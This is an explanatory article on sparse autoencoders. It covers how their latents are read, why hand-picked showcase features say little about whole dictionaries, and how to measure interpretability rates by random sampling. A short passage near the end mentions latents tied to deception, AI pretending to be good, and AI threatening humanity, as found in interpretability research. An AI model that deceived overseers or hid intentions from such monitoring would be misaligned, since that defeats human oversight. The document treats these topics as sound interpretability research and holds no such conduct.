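# How representative showcased features are of whole sparse dictionaries

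## Sparse dictionaries and how their features are read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It has thousands or millions of units and reconstructs each sample of that activity using only a few of them. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, bugs in computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge. The best-known publications on SAEs show a handful of these units, and readers may assume the rest are similar. To judge whether they are, readers need some knowledge of what an SAE computes and how people decide what a unit stands for.

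### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. Researchers train SAEs on vectors from several places in a model. One is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers inside it are the outputs of neurons. Another is the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to.

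Reading such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition: the model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) and lets the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the things are present at once. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons can also arise without it, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one neuron,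 either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires in only one context and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires in two, so training favours the mixed neuron.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE looks for the directions. Write *x* for an activation vector and *m* for the number of units in the SAE. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns *x* into *m* activations, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of *x*:

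$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit *i* is called a latent, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for. Many publications call it a "feature" instead. The full set of latents, each with its direction *d*ᵢ, is the dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the activation *z*ᵢ as how much of the latent is in use on a token, and the direction *d*ᵢ as what the latent represents.

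Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes activation, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. An SAE could reduce the L1 penalty to almost nothing, with the same reconstruction, by making every *z*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ᵢ long. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix each direction at length one, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

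Neither the sparsity term nor the reconstruction term measures whether a latent makes sense to a person. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) starts from the observation that SAEs that do as well as possible on both terms still routinely learn latents that mix several concepts. A latent has to be inspected to find out whether it is interpretable.

### Width, L0, explained variance and dead latents

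A dictionary's width is its number of latents, *m* above. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality as one minus the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 100%. All three Claude dictionaries had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%. Even in the smallest dictionary, fewer than 3 in 10,000 latents were active on a typical token.

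A latent is dead if it never or almost never fires on a large test corpus, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. They found that about 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents alive. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the same cutoff and reduced the dead share to 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. They did this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

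The number of latents counted as dead depends on the cutoff and the corpus. Bricken and colleagues checked their main dictionary of 4,096 latents on 100 million examples. They found 168 latents that never fired and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million, and they excluded both groups from later analysis. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports results for dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using 10 million tokens of web text. In the dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 15% never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. In those with about 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The wider dictionaries seem to hold more latents tied to particular data, so a latent may be dead on one corpus and active on another. Any percentage "of the dictionary" depends on whether its author counted the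 dead latents.

### Encoder types

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why ReLU encoders can activate a latent when its concept is absent. The latent's raw score, which is the input to the ReLU, is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, but the low scores are not always negative, and ReLU lets the small positive ones through. Lowering the bias would remove these false activations, but it would also reduce every genuine activation and so make the reconstruction worse. The L1 penalty adds to the problem by shrinking all activations toward zero. Newer encoders determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active.

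- With ReLU and an L1 penalty, a latent is active whenever its raw score is above zero, and the penalty teaches the encoder to keep most scores below that line.
- A Gated encoder computes a second score for each latent and lets the latent through only where that second score is positive.
- A TopK encoder keeps the *k* highest raw scores on each token and sets all the others to zero.
- A BatchTopK encoder spends the same budget over a whole batch of tokens, keeping the highest scores anywhere in it, so that a complicated token can have more than *k* active latents and a simple one fewer.
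- A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold for each latent and passes the raw score on unchanged if it exceeds that threshold.

The TopK type needs no L1 penalty, because *k* caps L0 directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced the batch-wide limit. According to Barez and colleagues, a single fixed threshold replaces this limit after training, so that a token's active latents do not depend on the rest of the batch. JumpReLU training penalises L0 itself and uses an approximate gradient because L0 is flat almost everywhere. JumpReLU and TopK are the types that appear most often in the literature. Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, its counterpart for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK.

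### How a latent is read

Training an SAE does not label its latents. To interpret a latent, researchers usually start with its top-activating texts. They run a large corpus through the model and the SAE, then collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this method MaxAct in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* and describe it as the most straightforward. *DECODE* (2026) gives two easy examples: a latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labeled mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is labeled misspellings.

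A more careful reader also samples the rest of the activation range. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a latent's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and five more from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Each quartile holds the same number of firings, whereas each equal interval covers the same span of activation strength, so the quartile scheme shows more weak firings when most firings are weak.

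A latent can also be interpreted from its effects on the model's output. Multiplying its direction by the model's output weights gives a list of the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. For the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, the tokens with the largest boost were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. Researchers can also subtract the latent's contribution on a real text and see which predictions get worse. Because the SAE trains only on activations, not their later effects, agreement between the text that activates a latent and its effects on the output is a real check on its label. The token list is most trustworthy in a one-layer model, where a latent acts on the output almost linearly because there are no later layers in between.

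Steering forces a latent to a chosen value while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent that seemed to mark errors in code. They first tested it on their own inputs, where it fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out a general label such as "typos". It also fired on division by zero. When they held the latent at three times its maximum activation on a prompt with correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

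People can read the examples and write labels for some dozens or hundreds of latents. For whole dictionaries, a language model does this instead, and an autointerp score measures how well each label predicts where its latent fires. Human readers also make mistakes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes raters who looked at 20 top examples, output effects and random weaker examples for each latent. It acknowledges that they probably still gave overconfident labels to some mixed latents and missed the patterns in some abstract ones.

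### Why top examples can mislead

Top-activating texts come from the top of a latent's activation range. If one concept activates a latent up to 10 and an unrelated one activates it only up to 6, the twenty strongest texts may all show the first concept, even if the second accounts for most of the firings. Bricken and colleagues adopted their 11 intervals because they had concluded that their earlier work relied too heavily on top-activating texts. Many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to a single concept at the top of their range but respond to several lower down.

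Even a good latent matches its concept less reliably when it fires weakly. Specificity is how often the named concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired, which is the latent's overall specificity. Its specificity was 25% at the faintest activations and 98% above a strength of 5. Its sensitivity was also imperfect, because it missed some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, on which a second Arabic latent fired.

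An older study of ordinary neurons shows most clearly how misleading top-activating examples can be. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated each of a set of neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list appeared to show a clear concept. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons and 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The paper's explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in the model's representation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction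 resemble one another. The study used whole-sentence vectors and neurons with no sparsity constraint. SAE latents are inactive on most tokens, which leaves less room for the effect, but using more than one corpus is important for both.

Activating texts also never show where a latent is off. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" fitted every activating example and scored highly, though it was far too broad. The remedy is to include texts on which the latent is off, preferably near misses.

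Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does, and they suspect that very weak ones mean little. This is a reasonable argument for paying less attention to weak activations when steering a model. It is less useful for working out what a latent responds to, because a label based on the strongest activations is meant to describe all of them.

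### One latent from activation to label

In an invented example, a dictionary has 16,384 latents and a ReLU encoder, and a model processes the sentence "The orchestra fell silent as the conductor raised her baton." At the token "conductor", the encoder weights for latent 4071 give 9.1, and its bias of −2.0 brings the raw score to 7.1. This is positive, so the latent is active at 7.1. At "silent", the weights give 1.2, so the raw score is −0.8 and the latent is off. About sixty other latents are active on "conductor". To rebuild the activation vector, the decoder multiplies the direction of latent 4071 by 7.1 and adds the result to the other latents' contributions.

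The latent fires 3,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens, so it is rare but alive. The twenty texts that activate it most strongly, with activations between 11 and 14, are all about people who conduct orchestras. The tokens it promotes include "orchestra" and "symphony", and steering with it turns a recipe into a concert review. A reader with only this evidence would label the latent "orchestral conductors".

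Samples with activations below 6 also include railway staff and copper wire. Of the latent's 3,000 firings, 1,900 concern orchestras, 700 trains and 400 electricity, all on the word "conductor". The first label therefore has a specificity of 63%. Its sensitivity is only 25%, because the corpus refers to orchestral conductors 7,600 times, often by name or as "the maestro", and the latent fires on a quarter of those references. The plainer label "the word 'conductor'" has a specificity of 100% and, since the word occurs 3,300 times, a sensitivity of 91%. "The word 'conductor', most strongly in music" would be better still. The latent seemed to track the idea of an orchestral conductor only because the first label was based on the top twenty texts alone.

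## What a few examples can show and what a random sample can show

A published report displays only a few latents, which its authors picked. Even if every label is right, these showcased features can be excellent evidence for one kind of claim about a dictionary and almost worthless for another.

An existence claim is that a dictionary contains at least one latent of a certain kind. A prevalence claim is about the share of its latents that have some property. A coverage claim is about how much of what the model represents or computes the dictionary captures. Bricken and colleagues treated these separately in 2023. They offered detailed studies of a few latents as an "existence proof", then asked how interpretable the typical latent is. They also asked how much of the model their interpretation explains, and said this was the question they were least able to answer.

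A dictionary can do well on prevalence and badly on coverage, or the reverse. Suppose a model represents a million concepts. A dictionary of 10,000 latents could miss 99% of the concepts even if every latent were interpretable. A dictionary of two million latents could capture every concept even if half its latents were meaningless.

### What one tested latent proves

One latent is enough to prove an existence claim, even if it was picked on purpose. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had cherry-picked theirs to be easy to analyze. A latent for Arabic script is easier to check than one for fantasy games, because a simple program can recognize Arabic characters but not text about fantasy games. Templeton and colleagues presented the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others only to show that interpretable latents exist in a large model, and they warned that the four were not representative.

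The important thing is how well the latent has held up in tests. Bricken and colleagues tested their Arabic latent for specificity, sensitivity and effects on the output. They also checked whether a single neuron already did the same job and whether a similar latent appeared in a second model with a different random start. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second model had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent's.

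Searching a large dictionary creates a risk of chance matches. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents against some property of the text at the usual 5% significance level, and none has anything to do with it, about 500 will still pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each latent a synthetic counterpart with similar statistical behavior but no extra information about the property. It keeps only latents that predict the property clearly better than their counterparts do. In one analysis, it selected 129 latents while holding the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. A simpler precaution is to choose a latent on one set of texts and test it on another.

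An existence claim is much harder to refute than to confirm, because refuting it means examining every latent. Readers can also easily infer too much from a true one. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

### Why showcased features cannot give a rate

The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about 12 million alive latents. A report could show the same 50 striking examples whether 0.1% of those latents were striking (12,000) or half were (6 million). The 50 examples prove that the rate is at least 50 in 12 million, or 0.0004%, but give almost no other information about it.

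If 0.1% of a dictionary's latents were striking, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. If half were striking, the sample would include about 50, so it would be easy to distinguish the two cases.

A prevalence claim needs a random-sample audit, which draws latents by chance from a stated population and rates every one drawn. The usual result is an interpretable-latent rate, the share of sampled latents that pass a stated test. The researcher should fix the sampling rule before looking at any latents. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise recommends constraints set in advance for a neighboring field, the study of explanations that show how a different input would have changed a model's decision. It found that cherry-picking there can look just like ordinary variation after the fact, even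 when outsiders can reproduce the stated procedure.

### How precise a sample is

Suppose 70 of 100 random latents pass. The sample rate is 70%, but the rate in the whole dictionary could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With *n* latents sampled, a sample rate of *p̂*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2}$$

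For 70 out of 100, the center is 69.3% and the margin is 8.8 points, so the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. For 21 out of 30 it runs from 52% to 83%, and for 700 out of 1,000 from 67% to 73%. Sampling ten times as many latents makes the interval about a third as wide. The size of the dictionary hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 100 latents give about the same precision for a dictionary of 4,000 as for one of 12 million.

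The textbook alternative is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1−*p̂*)/*n*), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). It works acceptably for 70 out of 100, where it gives 61% to 79%. But it gives 90% to 103% for 29 out of 30, and 100% with no uncertainty for 30 out of 30. The Wilson intervals for those last two results are 83% to 99% and 89% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated test results with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

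Audits of SAEs can be small enough for sampling error to matter. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* rated 30 random latents per layer and used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and so tends to be wider than necessary. A layer with a rate of 70% had an interval of 50.6% to 85.3%. Two other layers of the same model, GPT-2 Small, had rates of 80% and 60%. The margin of error on that difference is about 23 points, so the 20-point gap could be due to chance.

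All of these intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the ratings are correct. Suppose raters pass 95% of the latents that follow one concept but also 40% of the mixed ones. A true rate of 55% would then produce an observed rate of about 70%, and 55% lies outside the Wilson interval for 70 out of 100. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would still center near 70%.

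If none of *n* sampled latents has some property, the "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the share of the dictionary that has it. When that share is *p*, the chance of drawing none in *n* tries is (1−*p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With no hits among 100 latents, the upper bound is about 3%, which still allows 360,000 such latents among 12 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to medical reviewers for samples above 30, and says they should also ask how thorough the search for adverse effects was. The same applies to latents, since a rater who looks only at top-activating texts may miss the property. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular latent, a researcher would need to draw 95% of the dictionary.

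### Which latents count

A rate also depends on its denominator. In an invented dictionary of 100,000 latents, 20,000 are dead. Another 30,000 are alive but fire on no more than one token in 100,000, and half of these pass a test of interpretability. The remaining 50,000 fire more often, and 80% of them pass. If the dead latents count as failures, this one dictionary has three rates:

| Population | Latents | Passing | Rate |
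|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 100,000 | 55,000 | 55% |
| Alive latents | 80,000 | 55,000 | 69% |
| Latents above the firing threshold | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

The gap can be much larger in practice. In the 34-million-latent Claude dictionary, 65% of latents were dead, so a rate of 70% among alive latents would be under 25% of the full dictionary. Published rates often exclude dead latents. Bricken and colleagues excluded dead and near-dead latents, and the attention-layer audit removed every latent that did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs.

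Dead latents can reasonably be included or excluded, depending on the question. Somebody who wants to know what a random working latent will look like needs the rate among alive latents. Somebody deciding whether a wider dictionary is worth training has reason to count the dead ones too. Firing thresholds are riskier because they can exclude latents that work well. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the dataset used there. A threshold at that level would exclude most of the dictionary and give a rate only for latents that fire unusually often. That rate would overstate the dictionary's interpretability if rare latents are harder to interpret, as in the invented example, and understate it if they are easier. All three rates also count each latent once, regardless of how often it fires or how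 much it affects the output.

Even a well-defined population of latents comes from a single training run. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE with a different random seed. Frequent and clear latents tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a more favorable result for TopK SAEs, a consistency of about 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the matched latents of two runs are identical. The share of latents that are interpretable could stay steady even while individual latents change, but checking this requires more than one run.

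### Coverage needs a list from outside the dictionary

A sample of latents, however large, cannot show how many of the model's concepts the dictionary covers, because concepts missing from the dictionary cannot appear in the sample. A coverage test must start with a list of things the model represents, compiled without using the dictionary, and check which of them have latents. Templeton and colleagues did this with the boroughs of London, all of which Claude could name, and found latents for only about 60%.

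One missing item refutes the claim that a dictionary has a latent for everything on a list, but the dictionary may still hold the information in a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A perfect score on one list would establish coverage only of that list. To generalize further, the items would have to be a fair sample of what the model represents, and nobody has a complete inventory to sample from.

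Bricken and colleagues also put the question in other ways, asking what fraction of the layer's contribution to prediction they have made interpretable, or how much of the model's behavior they can understand. The first doesn't require a list of concepts, but it measures something different, because a dictionary could account for most of a model's predictive performance and still lack a rare concept that matters a great deal in a few cases.

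### Which uses need which claim

For many purposes, it is enough that some good latents exist. A researcher who wants ideas about how a model works needs some informative latents and can ignore the others, and someone steering the model needs one latent with a tested effect. The proportion of good latents matters when somebody plans to use latents that nobody has checked individually, for example by reading the labels of every latent active on a prompt. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a good part of the resulting interpretation will be wrong too.

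Ruling something out is the most demanding use of a dictionary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and so show that certain kinds of mechanism are absent. To rule out a hidden concept this way, a researcher would have to examine every latent, interpret each correctly, and know that the dictionary has left out nothing relevant. A random sample fails the first requirement because it covers only some of the latents. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to check every feature for safety assumes a strong version of the idea that models are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue. If so, there may be no complete list for a dictionary to match.

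### The case for discovering unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-developed argument about what SAEs are good for. Peng, Movva and colleagues try to explain why large evaluations have found SAEs worse than simple baselines while other researchers keep getting useful results from them. They argue that the two groups set different tasks. In the disappointing evaluations, the researcher names a concept beforehand and supplies it as an input, whereas in the successful work the concept is an output. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer the question, even if the concept itself is a familiar one such as surprise.

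One of the negative results comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly, even with scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled data. Peng and colleagues also discuss an evaluation by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at steering. Peng and colleagues think neither result is surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and developers already train models to follow instructions.

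One method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to generate hypotheses about text data, such as what makes people click on headlines. Researchers train the SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. Researchers also used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. Right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, although the word came only at the end of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

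This holds up well as an argument from existence. To discover hypotheses, a researcher needs only some latents that point to useful concepts, and can then set the SAE aside. If a latent leads the researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, people or a language model can label the headlines about protests so that the idea can be tested directly. A latent that misses half of those headlines can still lead to a true hypothesis, even though it would make a poor protest detector.

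The distinction between claims also helps explain the pattern Peng and colleagues noticed. The dictionary has to cover a particular concept if a researcher names it first, but one good latent among thousands is enough if any predictive concept will do. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a classifier can combine several latents to make up for a missing one, and information lost in the reconstruction probably matters too.

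If most of the selected latents have no clear meaning, people will waste more time on bad labels, but testing the labels on fresh data should eliminate those that fail. Because the selected latents are not a random sample, labels that pass the test do not establish how interpretable the rest of the dictionary is.

The argument is weakest when discovery is close to auditing. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find undesirable behaviors in language models and the input features that affect high-stakes decisions. An SAE could well reveal a bias that nobody had thought to look for, and a direct test could then confirm it or rule it out. But that test cannot reveal a bias for which the dictionary has no latent, so an audit that finds nothing is not evidence of a fair model unless there is separate evidence that the dictionary covers the relevant biases.

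Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. The title of their 2025 version, as cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), ended with "not to act on known concepts", but the 2026 version drops those words from its title and cites newer, more favorable results on such tasks. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider those tasks the most important, and that success at discovery would give these researchers little reason to invest more in SAEs.

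## How landmark reports chose the features they displayed

The best-known SAE reports state openly that their examples were picked. The researchers searched their dictionaries in different ways, however, and each search method finds some kinds of latent easily but almost never finds others.

### Concepts that a short program can recognize

Bricken and colleagues first chose four kinds of text that a short program can recognize, and then looked for latents. The four were Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. For each kind, they mainly studied the latent that was most active on it. Their program treated DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and base64 as random strings of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. Arabic and Hebrew were easier to recognize because each script has its own range of character codes.

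Comparing the DNA latent with a program that identifies DNA sequences is a strict test, because the program's definition of DNA doesn't depend on what the latent does. The latent's activity had a correlation of 0.8 with the program's output. Some of the disagreement arose because the program missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA.

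But if a program can recognize a kind of text this easily, an SAE can probably learn a clean latent for it easily too. All four kinds have distinctive characters and tend to come in long runs. Their features are close to what this reference calls surface features, which are latents explained by a token, fixed phrase, syntactic form or formatting pattern alone. An abstract feature follows a meaning or function across different wordings. A reader who judged the dictionary by these four might expect its features to be very precise but to track mostly surface patterns.

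The four displayed latents made up about 0.1% of the 4,096 in the main dictionary. The team also published a viewer with every latent from 90 dictionaries, and a page showing all the latents active on each token of 25 texts. That page is a good corrective to a hand-picked list because it includes latents regardless of quality, although it still favors those that fire often.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and code error features

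Templeton and colleagues first presented four features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from their largest dictionary, while those for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure came from their smallest. The team wanted features with straightforward interpretations because Claude 3 Opus would grade how well each label fitted the text, and such grading is more reliable when the label is simple.

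Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations per latent on a scale from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for a label that cleanly identified it. Strong activations fitted their labels closely, and weaker ones less well. The bridge latent also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit latent covered trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and it fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Because the team had picked the four latents partly to make this grading work, readers can't assume that the rest of the dictionary would grade as well.

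The bridge latent also passed harder tests. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, it had the highest average activation of any latent in every language shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent that detected only a fixed string of characters could not produce all these results, so they are strong evidence that at least one latent responds to a particular landmark across languages and media.

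For more sophisticated latents, the team searched programming text, where they could tell precisely whether something was correct. They found the code error latent, which fired on "rihgt", and another for addition. The addition latent fired on the name of a function that added its inputs, but not when a function with the same name multiplied them. It also fired on a function that did its adding only by calling another function. When the researchers forced the addition latent on, the model gave 3 as the printed output of code that multiplied 1 by 2.

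The code error latent also fired on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and false assertions such as 1==2. Templeton and colleagues did not claim it covered every kind of error and suspected that many other latents represented errors too. In one demonstration, setting the latent to a large negative value led the model to rewrite faulty code without the bug. This worked only after the team added an extra prompt marker, and they called the example "somewhat delicate".

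The code error latent was unusual. The same report displays a group of simpler code latents that together look like syntax highlighting. The team chose these mainly because they fired on some Python examples. They also fired on related languages such as Java, but not on distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers expected more abstract latents to span more programming languages, but the code error latent was the only concrete example they had found.

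Templeton and colleagues found several other categories of features by manual inspection, including features for people such as Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin, for countries such as Rwanda and Iceland, and for positions in a list. They presented these categories to give a sense of what the dictionaries contained and did not try to be complete.

### How a search shapes the display

Nobody can read through 12 million alive latents, so the team needed ways to search them. Their main one was to write a prompt about a concept and look at the most active latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were:

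1. the Golden Gate Bridge latent
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, across languages
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Only the first became famous, and some of the others track little more than wording.

The top latents on a prompt often concerned syntax, punctuation or particular words, which the team wasn't looking for. The team therefore used sets of prompts, keeping the latents that were active on all of them and dropping any that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. This is a sensible way to find a concept, but it is designed to remove surface features. In a hypothetical example, a prompt activates 80 surface features and 20 abstract ones. Filtering with a negative prompt in the same format removes 72 of the surface features and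 2 of the abstract ones. The share of abstract features rises from 20% to 69%, although the dictionary is unchanged.

The most eerie display in the report came from this kind of subtraction. The team asked the model questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and dropped the latents that were also active for questions about the weather. The 12 latents they listed included ones for ghosts and souls, for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and for being trapped. The list also had latents for quotation marks, words of negation and insincere replies such as "I'm fine". Templeton and colleagues urged caution, since a model might use a latent about dangerous AI simply to produce a statement that its training made it harmless. Another reason for caution is that the subtraction removed the latents that questions about the model share with ordinary conversation.

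The safety-related latents also reflect what the researchers went looking for. In some cases, they had Claude write prompts on a theme, such as AIs pretending to be good. They found a latent for insecure code by fitting a simple classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They considered such latents unsurprising, because a model's training text contains many stories of betrayal and killer robots. They also said they had not shown that any of these latents were useful for safety.

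#### Ranking by effect

Another way to choose features is to rank latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one pushes the model toward one answer over another. The team tried this on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model must say how he feels. The two latents that most favored "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking by average activation gave a less interesting list, with several latents that fire on the marker at the start of a text, then the latent for wanting to be alone, then one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

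The two rankings differed even more for a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. Ranking by effect is better for learning how the model reached its answer. But a reader who takes these five latents as typical of those active on the prompt will greatly overestimate how much of the activity concerned basketball and geography.

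Templeton and colleagues called this example "somewhat cherry-picked". With different comparison answers, the method could find vaguer latents related to trivia questions or places. For some other prompts, it found mostly latents tied to the output or to low-level details of the input. They suspected that the interesting steps in those cases happened before or after the middle layer, the one on which they had trained the SAEs.

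#### Neighbors, labels and steering

A researcher who already has one good latent can map its neighbors, the latents with the most similar directions. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. Such a map makes a dictionary look well organized, but it starts from a latent that somebody had already found interpretable. It can also make a topic look richer than it is, because part of the detail comes from dividing a concept more finely. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

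Automated labels made all these searches easier, because the team could see at a glance what a latent probably represented. With labels for a whole dictionary, anyone can also search for a keyword such as "deception". This search misses latents whose labels are too vague to contain the word, so it mostly filters out uninterpretable latents before anyone looks at them. Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the results. For example, a search for "orchestra" would return the invented "conductor" latent from earlier, even though more than a third of its firings concern trains or electricity.

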